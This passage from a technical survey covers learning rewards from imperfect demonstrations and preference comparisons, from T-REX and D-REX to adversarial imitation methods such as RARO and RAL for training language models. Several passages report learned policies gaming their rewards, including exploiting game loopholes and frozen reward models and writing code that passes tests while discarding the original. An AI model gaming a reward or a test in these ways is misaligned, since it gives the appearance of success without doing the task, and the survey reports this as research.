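Even with every recorded feature, the plain reward explained only 63 per cent of the intensive-care decisions. Clinicians may have relied on bedside assessments that the database lacks, but they may also have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. A patient-specific correction would fit a careless doctor's habits as readily as it would fit the effects of those assessments. Benac and colleagues state that they assume near-optimal clinicians, and that someone who trusts the records more than the doctors would treat the unexplained decisions as mistakes.

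### Giving some demonstrations more weight

If a data set mixes good and bad demonstrations, one remedy is to give the good ones more weight. In two methods by Wu and colleagues (2019), 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, an annotator gives some of the demonstrations a confidence score for how likely they are to be optimal. 2IWIL predicts scores for the rest and then runs adversarial imitation with each demonstration weighted by its score, while IC-GAIL combines the two steps in one objective. For the demonstrator who makes the right choice 80 per cent of the time, average scores of 0.9 for good actions and 0.3 for bad ones would give weighted data with 0.72 parts good to 0.06 parts bad. The share of good actions in the learner's target would then rise from 80 to 92 per cent. Both methods need somebody who can grade behaviour, and annotators may disagree.

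*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) introduced UID, which needs no grades. It treats the demonstrations as unlabelled, whereas the positive-unlabelled methods for success examples treat the learner's data as unlabelled. UID assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations resembles the learner's current behaviour. It subtracts that share and trains the discriminator to count only the remainder, $\rho_E - \alpha\rho_\pi$, as the demonstrator's. Early in training the learner performs badly, so the subtraction mostly removes bad demonstrations.

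The 80–20 demonstrator shows how this works and what its limits are. The table uses $\alpha = 0.7$, which worked best in most of Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Learner takes the good action | Remainder, good | Remainder, bad | What the learner is pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.15 | the good action only |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 80–20, so no change |
| 95% | 0.135 | 0.165 | the bad action |

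A weak learner gets a cleaner target than it would from GAIL, but a learner that has overtaken the demonstrator is pulled back toward the demonstrator's level, just as in GAIL. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that training reaches its optimum only when the learner matches the whole mixture of demonstrations, including the bad ones. They present this as a useful curriculum that starts with the best examples and gradually adds the others. The later part is a defect for an engineer who wants the best behaviour in the data, and the gains in the experiments presumably come from the earlier part.

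Those gains were moderate in tests by Wang and colleagues, who mixed demonstrations from one optimal policy with equal amounts from three worse ones. The worse policies were either saved partway through training or had noise added to their actions. Adding UID to two adversarial methods raised the score in all 12 comparisons on three MuJoCo tasks, by 8 to 52 per cent. The improvement over GAIL alone was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in four of six cases. 2IWIL came close on two tasks, but its confidence scores came from the true reward. A rival method that derives its weights from the discriminator did best when half the demonstrations were optimal, and lost its advantage over GAIL when fewer than a quarter were.

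An earlier positive-unlabelled version of GAIL, which still counts every demonstration as good, did no better than GAIL on these mixtures. But a similar loss was the best regulariser on the two tasks with human demonstrations in Orsini and colleagues' study. Overfitting to human quirks may therefore have been a larger problem there than a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

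Wang and colleagues also tested UID on ten recordings of people using a simulated robot arm to fit nuts onto pegs. They counted three recordings as optimal, and UID scored highest of the five methods they compared. UID requires no labels, but the user still has to choose $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ using the true reward of the resulting policies, which would be unavailable in the situations UID is meant for.

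## How rankings and comparisons relax the assumption

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task is better even if they could do neither well. A learner can fit a reward to such preference comparisons without assuming that anyone in the recordings acted well. It needs a model of the person judging instead, and most methods use the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a piece of behaviour $\tau$, the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

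$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}.$$

The Boltzmann-rational rule with $\beta = 1$ can be applied to a choice between two recordings. If their returns are 3 and 2, the probability of preferring the one with the higher return is 0.73. It is the same for returns of 103 and 102, because only the difference counts. With a difference of 3, the probability is 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to predict who will win. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A program learns a reward by looking for the one that makes the recorded judgements most probable.

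### What two failures can teach

In the flat with a hall, a kitchen and a study, a robot that always goes to the kitchen leaves no evidence about which of the other rooms is better. Suppose somebody records two bad runs, one in which the robot stays in the hall and one in which it goes to the study and stays there. GAIL would copy both, although neither is worth copying. But if a judge ranks the study run higher, the learner can infer that the study has a higher reward than the hall, and the robot will go to the study when the kitchen is locked.

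If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison puts a linear constraint on the weights, $w\cdot(\Phi(\tau_1)-\Phi(\tau_2)) > 0$, where $\Phi$ is a run's feature totals. Optimal demonstrations give constraints of the same form, but only between the best run and the others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that a full set of correct comparisons, which includes every comparison with the optimal run, rules out every reward that optimal demonstrations rule out, and some others too. However, a few comparisons between poor runs can leave more rewards possible than one perfect demonstration does, and Kim and colleagues' proof that a ranking estimator can stay wrong relied on missing comparisons.

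Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, argue that each random comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that remain, so that seven comparisons would remove 99 per cent of them. This is too optimistic, because a reward close to the true one ranks most pairs the same way, so a random comparison seldom rules it out. With two features and comparisons in random directions, the share of candidate weights that survives $k$ comparisons is on average $1/(k+1)$. Seven comparisons then leave an eighth of the candidates, and removing 99 per cent takes 99 comparisons, although those that remain tend to resemble the true reward.

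### T-REX: a reward from ranked runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

1. Somebody ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs.
2. The program picks two demonstrations at random and cuts a piece of equal length from each, typically 50 to 100 steps.
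3. It labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
4. A neural network scores every state in both pieces, and the program adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts the labels. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for thousands of pairs.
5. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy on the finished reward.

Cutting the runs into pieces produces thousands of training examples from a dozen demonstrations, but some of the labels are wrong because a good run can contain a bad stretch. In the Atari games, the piece from the better run never starts earlier than the piece from the worse one, which biases the network toward rewarding progress through the game. T-REX doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions, and it learns the reward without running anything in the environment.

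For the main tests, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from policies at early stages of training and ranked them by true reward. The table shows how far each of three simulated robots travelled, for the poorest and the best set of demonstrations.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, poorest | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
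| HalfCheetah, best | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, poorest | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, best | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, poorest | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, best | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

Robots trained with T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, the exception being Ant with the better set of demonstrations. Those trained with GAIL did so only on Hopper, where GAIL's always-positive reward also reinforces staying upright.

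They then tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations each. In a separate run, they replaced the true ranking with one from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched the demonstrations in pairs. They collected six judgements per pair and took the majority vote.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | GAIL | Workers' rankings that were correct | T-REX, workers' ranking |
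|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The huge score on Q\*bert is not good evidence for the learned reward, because that reward predicted true scores poorly in the game. The policy found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

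The comparison with GAIL on Atari is weak evidence about the effect of imperfect demonstrators. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial methods failed on these games even with near-optimal demonstrations. The Atari score for every method is also the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. The robot tests are fairer, although GAIL had no access to the rankings there either.

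T-REX also learned from people who played badly. Given 12 recordings of novices per game, again ranked by true score, it beat the best novice at Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice at Ms Pacman and scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. The ranking doesn't have to come from a judge. When Brown and colleagues ordered the robot demonstrations by when the training program produced them, assuming that later attempts are better, T-REX did about as well on most of the sets.

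### D-REX: rankings from added noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum's 2019 paper also introduced disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which makes its own rankings. D-REX clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone at increasing noise levels $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of replacing each of the clone's actions with a random one. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

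This rests on the assumption that noise makes the clone worse. Suppose that the clone takes the best action with probability $b$ in every state, and that there are $n$ actions. The share of wrong actions is

$$(1-b)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

For a clone that picks the best of ten actions 70 per cent of the time, the share rises from 30 per cent without noise to 60 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 90 per cent at $\epsilon = 1$. The share rises with $\epsilon$ only if the clone does better than chance, that is, if $b$ is greater than $1/n$.

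The demonstrator who slips 20 per cent of the time meets this condition. D-REX ranks the noise-free runs highest, infers that the good action is better, and can train a policy that never slips. The condition fails for the drivers who use route A on 70 per cent of trips because most have never heard of the shortcut, route B. A clone of these drivers takes route B on only 30 per cent of trips. Pure noise would raise that to 50 per cent, so noise improves the driving. D-REX would rank the trips the wrong way round and learn that A is better, as maximum-entropy inference did. A judge who compared arrival times would rank them correctly.

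Brown and colleagues checked the assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and in all nine the clone's score fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains, and that D-REX treats all the demonstrations as equally skilled.

On these nine tasks, D-REX learned from one or ten demonstrations by a partly trained policy and beat the best demonstration on eight. The gains ranged from 11 per cent on Seaquest to 418 per cent on HalfCheetah, excluding Q\*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. On Hopper, GAIL scored 2,700 and D-REX 2,072. These figures too are the best of three runs.

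### When extrapolation is justified

Both methods train a policy to go beyond anything in the data, so the learned reward has to be right about behaviour that nobody ranked. Brown, Goo and Niekum give a sufficient condition. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return, $J_D$ the demonstrator's and $\epsilon_{max}$ the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

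$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's feature totals are from those of the best policy. In the two-room flat, the best return is 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.1 per state, the last term is 2. A demonstrator who earns 6 leaves a gap of 3, which is enough if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is below 1. A demonstrator who earns 8 leaves a gap of only 1, so the guarantee fails.

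A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, but poor demonstrations may also make the reward less accurate. We cannot check the condition from the rankings, because it limits the error in every state, including those no demonstration reached. Suppose three demonstrators drive at 20, 30 and 40 kilometres an hour, and a judge ranks the faster ones higher. A reward that keeps rising with speed fits this ranking, and so does one that peaks at 50, but a policy trained on the first would drive as fast as the car could go.

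Extrapolation is therefore justified when there is independent reason to think that whatever separates the better demonstrations from the worse ones will keep mattering in the same way. The robot tests met this condition because the task was to move forward as fast as possible. Extrapolation can fail, as in Pong, where T-REX's reward favoured long games without a clear winner, which are better than losing badly but don't lead to a win. In Hero, the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies, and a run that scores a little higher may contain no hint of what comes next. *SPLASH!* (2025) also lists long games such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as a weakness of T-REX.

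A simpler remedy is to ask the judge about the new behaviour once the learner produces it, rather than hope that the trend holds.

### Comparing clips of the learner's own behaviour

Christiano and colleagues learn a reward from comparisons, without demonstrations. While the policy acts in the environment and trains on the current reward estimate, the program picks pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The program then refits the reward to all the answers so far. To choose the pairs, it trains several reward networks and picks those for which their predictions differ most.

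They also adjust the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. In the plain model, one mistaken answer about a pair whose returns differ by 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the program would distort the reward a good deal to fit it. With the adjustment, every answer has a probability of at least 5 per cent.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers from people produced policies nearly as good as ones trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people gave 5,500 answers. Policies trained on answers from a simulated judge, which always chose the clip with the higher score, came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong with 3,300 answers, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. People's answers were usually about as useful as the simulated judge's, or slightly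 less so. The human results come from a single training run per task.

The method could also teach behaviors that nobody could demonstrate. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to do backflips and land upright each time.

Two of the failures relate to the judge's role. With human answers, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. When they collected all the answers at the start of training, the Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. T-REX failed similarly on Pong, and for the same reason, because nobody judged the behaviour that the fixed reward encouraged.

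### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Each comparison carries little information, and a learner that acts at random may never do anything worth comparing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations and then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons. A simulated judge gave most of the answers. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games. Without demonstrations, the learner made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

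The learner seldom beat its demonstrators, who were much better players than those in the T-REX study. Brown and colleagues compare its scores with 3,400 answers to those of the best demonstrations. It scored higher on Pong (19 against 0), Enduro (1,200 against 803) and, narrowly, Breakout (85 against 79), but far lower on Hero (35,000 against 99,320) and Seaquest (500 against 101,120). They attribute the shortfall to a term in the policy's training that keeps the demonstrator's actions rated above all others, which reintroduces the assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator.

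A labelling shortcut also reintroduced the assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues had the program generate extra comparisons in which a demonstration clip always beat one of the learner's early clips. This helped on the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt on Breakout, because the human players had never learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

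Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new policies on them. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies exploited loopholes in the reward models, so the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. They saw no lasting failure of this kind when the judge kept answering during training. VICE gets the same benefit from fresh negatives.

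A GAIL discriminator is difficult to combine with comparisons, because its output depends on the current policy and cannot rank anything once the policy matches the demonstrator. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) solves this by having the discriminator estimate $\log(q/\pi)$, where $q$ is the demonstrator's probability of an action and $\pi$ the learner's. Adding $\log\pi$ leaves $\log q$, which does not depend on the learner. The method, AILP, sums $\log q$ over each run and applies a penalty whenever the run the judge preferred has the lower total. Taranovic and colleagues found the Bradley–Terry loss less stable here, probably because it keeps pushing two totals apart after they are in the right order.

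AILP assumes that the judge prefers whatever the demonstrator would be more likely to do. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that its two training signals may conflict. In the two-route example, if the demonstrators take A on 70 per cent of trips, $\log q$ is 0.85 higher for A. If the judge prefers the shortcut, the signals conflict, and the outcome depends on a weight that the engineer sets.

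Later hybrids treat both demonstrations and comparisons as rankings. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) trains a reward function to satisfy the rankings and a policy to maximise that reward. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, present LEOPARD, which accepts any combination of comparisons, good demonstrations and failed ones. LEOPARD extends the Bradley–Terry model to a choice among several runs. If a demonstration has a return of 3 and the learner's two runs have returns of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the demonstration is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1) \approx 0.67$.

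Brown, Ek and Mullins report that LEOPARD outperforms AILP when it has both demonstrations and comparisons. However, LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner ever does. If the learner overtakes the demonstrator, LEOPARD labels the better behaviour as worse, just as GAIL does. Their tests were unlikely to reveal this, because the demonstrators had trained on the true reward. The simulated judge's errors also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the method assumes.

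In some current work, a program makes the comparisons. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against simulated traffic and uses the policy's returns to rank the traffic scenes. An adaptation of AILP that kept updating its comparisons led to a crash rate of 0.29. A different method that made all its comparisons at the start led to 0.38, slightly worse than the 0.34 from replaying recorded traffic. The two methods differ in more than when they make comparisons, but the result is consistent with what happened on Pong.

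### What the judge has to get right

Comparisons remove the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, but the learner now assumes that the person judging is noisily rational. This is much easier to satisfy in one respect, because a judge needs only to recognise the better of two attempts. Random mistakes do limited harm, since they shrink the inferred difference between the attempts without reversing it. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated rankings with about 15 per cent of the pairs reversed. Having several judges vote also removes many random errors.

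But judging is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A judge who always picks the worse clip gives the same answers as a judge with the opposite preferences who always picks the better one. That case is far-fetched, but ordinary bias does occur. People judging Montezuma's Revenge marked clips down when the character died, although dying costs no points. Ibarz and colleagues got clearly worse results with human judges than with the simulated judge in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beam Rider.

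One problem is that people do not judge a clip by adding up its reward, as the model assumes. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen. In one clip it spends three steps in the kitchen and then one in the hall, and in another it spends three steps in the hall and then one in the kitchen. The returns are 3 and 1, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the first clip 88 per cent of the time. Many people would choose the second, because the robot is heading the right way. Rewarding progress like this can help the learner. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and Christiano and colleagues' learner did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true score. It can also mislead the learner, as the badly designed bonus for the bicycle did. Ibarz and colleagues found that their judges favoured clips in which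 the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and that this created "reward pits" where the policy repeated the same useless movements.

Ranking whole demonstrations raises a further problem. Kim and colleagues point out that when people are good at different things, it is hard to say who did better overall.

The most serious errors come from what the judge cannot see. Suppose a robot arm can fetch a mug slowly, or quickly while knocking over a glass that is usually outside the picture. A judge who sees the glass fall always chooses the slow clip, while a judge who does not see it chooses the quick one 73 per cent of the time. If the glass is visible in 30 per cent of the comparisons, the slow clip wins 49 per cent of them overall. The learned reward is then slightly higher for the quick movement, and a policy that maximises it will knock over the glass every time. A second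 camera would fix this error by showing judges the glass. More comparisons would only make the wrong result more certain, and a majority vote would make it worse, since most judges who can't see the glass choose the quick clip.

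## Adversarial imitation in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This can be treated as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Recorded answers are then demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on them, is behavioural cloning, because it raises the probability of each recorded token given the recorded text before it. It also has cloning's weakness, because the model is trained on recorded text but in use continues its own text, including its mistakes.

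Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that transitions in text generation are known and deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. This removes the random outcomes that complicated maximum-entropy inference and AIRL. AIRL's recovery theorem still does not apply, because each partial text has only one predecessor, which leaves out most of the links between states that the theorem needs. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the wider use of IRL in training language models.

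Much of the recent interest in adversarial imitation comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. This works for arithmetic, but nobody can write such a program for poems. Adversarial imitation offers a substitute for tasks like this, where good answers exist to learn from.

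### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), which trains a model to reason using only questions and reference answers. Behavioral cloning is difficult here because the reference answers come without reasoning. The probability that the policy gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to that answer, $\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z \mid q)$, and there are far too many chains to add up.

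They therefore learn a reward $r(a,q)$ for answers. A policy that maximises this reward, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a fixed model $\pi_0$, gives answers with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid q)\, e^{\,r(a,q)/\beta}.$$

The reward should make the reference answers as probable as possible under this policy. Differentiating their average log probability $L$ gives

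$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

This is the same demonstrated-minus-expected rule as in the taxi study, applied to answers instead of routes. The reward no longer depends on the reasoning, so reinforcement learning has to find reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

The simplest discriminator would read one answer and classify it as the demonstrator's or the policy's. As the policy improves, such a critic ends up guessing, and its guesses make a noisy reward. RARO's critic instead reads the question with two answers, one from each source. It reasons in writing and then picks the answer it takes to be the demonstrator's, or declares a tie. These are the rewards for the two mathematical tasks:

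| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the demonstrator's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the critic maximizes its reward by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure. In one run, it converged on declaring ties for about 70 per cent of pairs.

A single language model serves as both policy and critic. In each round it writes 16 answers to each question and compares each answer with the reference answer. A single update then trains it on both tasks, reinforcing outputs that scored above the average for the same prompt. Half of the critic's pairs come from a store of the policy's earlier answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, the critic's reward began to swing after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled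 every pair a tie.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on DeepMath, a set of mathematical problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and removing one component at a time. The full method answered 41.3 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.4 per cent without the stored answers, 35.9 without the critic's written reasoning, 36.9 with a critic that reads one answer at a time, 38.6 without ties and 39.4 with separate models for the two roles. Supervised fine-tuning scored 35.7, so adversarial training without either the stored answers or the critic's reasoning did about as well as cloning. The standard deviations are about 1.9 points, so the drop from using separate models could be chance.

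### Countdown, DeepMath and poems

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath covers mathematics more generally. In the third task, the model writes a poem from a short description, and GPT-5 compares it with a published poem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and the percentage of comparisons that the model's poem won for the third. All the models are Qwen2.5 models.

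| Task and parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | Best method without a verifier, except RARO | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5 billion | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
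| Poetry, 3 billion | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The third column shows the best of four baselines: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on explanations that the model wrote for the reference answers, repeated training on pairs that favour the reference answer over the model's own, and reinforcement learning with the model's own probability of the reference answer as the reward. The last was the strongest on DeepMath but nearly useless on the other two tasks.

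RARO comes within about 3 points of training with a verifier on Countdown but stays 7 to 10 points behind on DeepMath, and larger models do not clearly close the gap. This difference is expected, because checking a Countdown answer takes a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often requires solving the problem, so the critic there can hardly be better than the policy it judges.

The gains also depend on how many tokens the model can use to reason. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1 per cent with 256 tokens per answer, well below supervised fine-tuning, and 61.3 per cent with 4,096. The trained critic can also choose among several answers by a knockout tournament, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's DeepMath score from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent with 16 answers per question. On poetry the tournament left the win rate at 25.0 per cent, so the critic was apparently little help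 in telling that model's better poems from its worse ones. Poetry training was also unstable, with oscillating rewards.

### What the discriminator reads

Four other methods differ in what the discriminator reads and how its output becomes a reward. GAD (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*) uses a stronger model as the demonstrator, with access only to the text it produces. R-AIRL (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) uses demonstrations that include the reasoning and scores it token by token. VARL (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Right in the Right Way*) combines a discriminator with a verifier. Reinforced Adversarial Learning, or RAL (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*), is closest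 to RARO, but its discriminator is a separate model that can be much larger than the policy. In the table, $D$ is the probability that the text came from the demonstrator, except in R-AIRL, where it is the probability of good reasoning.

| Method | What the discriminator reads | Policy's reward | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | whole responses | discriminator's score | a stronger model to query |
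| R-AIRL | reasoning and answer | average of $\log D - \log(1-D)$ over tokens | written reasoning |
| VARL | chosen features of the answer | $D$ if the verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0 | a verifier |
| RAL | question and final answer | $D$, or 0 for a badly formatted answer | – |

Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently outperforms ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger model's outputs. Zhu and Wang write that the student first warms up by supervised training on the stronger model's answers, and the discriminator then has its own warm-up. The student's answers are therefore already fairly similar to the stronger model's when adversarial training begins.

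R-AIRL was less stable when it rewarded every token. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8 per cent when the discriminator scored only the last token of each solution and 38.4 per cent when it scored all of them. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1 per cent and a verifier 89.0 per cent. With the best reward spacing for each case, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and data set, but never beat the verifier. Token scores are more useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in a correct solution, the sharpest fall in reward was within seven tokens of the error in up to 86 per cent of cases, against 56 per cent by chance.

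VARL multiplies the verifier and discriminator signals, so resemblance to human work counts only among answers that pass the verifier's check. In a bug-fixing task, it raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept changes about as small as those people make. Training on the verifier alone produced programs that passed the tests but kept little of the original code. Training on the discriminator alone kept changes small but did not improve accuracy, which suggests that a discriminator learns to recognise the appearance of a good repair more easily than its correctness.

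Bou and colleagues got much better results with a discriminator alone, which they call a judge. It takes the question and the final answer as input, without the reasoning, and outputs a single letter. They tested it on four-digit multiplication, on a version of Countdown in which the policy edits a small program, and on finding a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The figures are percentages of the maximum score.

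| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6 billion) | 94.9 (4 billion) | 93.8 |
| Countdown with code | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7 billion) | 87.8 (32 billion) | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5 | 77.3 (8 billion) | 81.6 (32 billion) | 67.9 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer than the verifier baselines. On the third task, the lead is clear. When every attempt at a question is wrong, a verifier gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing, while a judge can still score a nearly right attempt higher than the others. But plain cloning did better on that task than both RAL and the verifier.

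The claim that reference answers alone supply the reward also needs qualifying, because the judge's instructions describe the multiplication references as exact products and list the rules of a valid Countdown solution. A large judge that can already do arithmetic can apply such a description, and training mainly has to teach it to do so. This may partly explain why Damani and colleagues saw no meaningful gain in accuracy from a discriminator alone on almost the same Countdown task. Their discriminator was also no larger than the policy, and Bou and colleagues found that small judges stopped helping or made the policy worse. Nobody has shown that a judge can infer a standard that is neither in its instructions nor learned in earlier training.

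### Learning style in place of quality

A discriminator only has to find some difference between two sources of text, and length or formatting is often enough. Fanconi and colleagues measured the harm this causes by labelling every demonstration as good and everything the policy wrote as bad. With these labels, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31 per cent on GSM8K, and the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18.

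Their remedy is to label a solution by the policy as good if it ends in the same answer as the demonstration, so that text in the policy's style appears among both the good and the bad examples. Accuracy rose to 56 per cent and the correlation to 0.47. They then added demonstrations with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that the demonstrator's style appeared in both groups as well. This raised the correlation to 0.54 and cut the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, though accuracy barely changed.

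Fanconi and colleagues overstate when they describe the method as free of verifiers. In GSM8K the demonstration ends in the correct number, so comparing final answers acts as a verifier, and most of the improvement came from that comparison. It would not help with poems, where two good answers never match.

Another approach is to limit the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories grew and shrank in response. They replaced each story with a summary of its plot, style and tone, written by another language model, which made training steadier and led to a higher reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator to a small set of features of the whole response, which also makes the learned reward interpretable. Both methods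 depend on someone choosing the right features. If a summary doesn't mention clumsy sentences, for example, the policy isn't trained to avoid them.

Bou and colleagues argue that the problem can resolve itself during training. Once the policy has copied the length and formatting of the references, those features no longer separate the two sources, and a capable judge has to rely on deeper differences. Żołna and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for robots, whose discriminators relied more on irrelevant details as training went on. Both findings can be right, because a robot can't remove a difference in the lighting of its camera images, whereas a language model can change almost anything about its text. Bou and colleagues' argument does require the judge to keep learning. When the policy trained against a frozen judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) to write abstracts of biomedical papers, the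 reward kept rising while 125 of 128 abstracts converged on microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the policy, the abstracts covered varied subjects.

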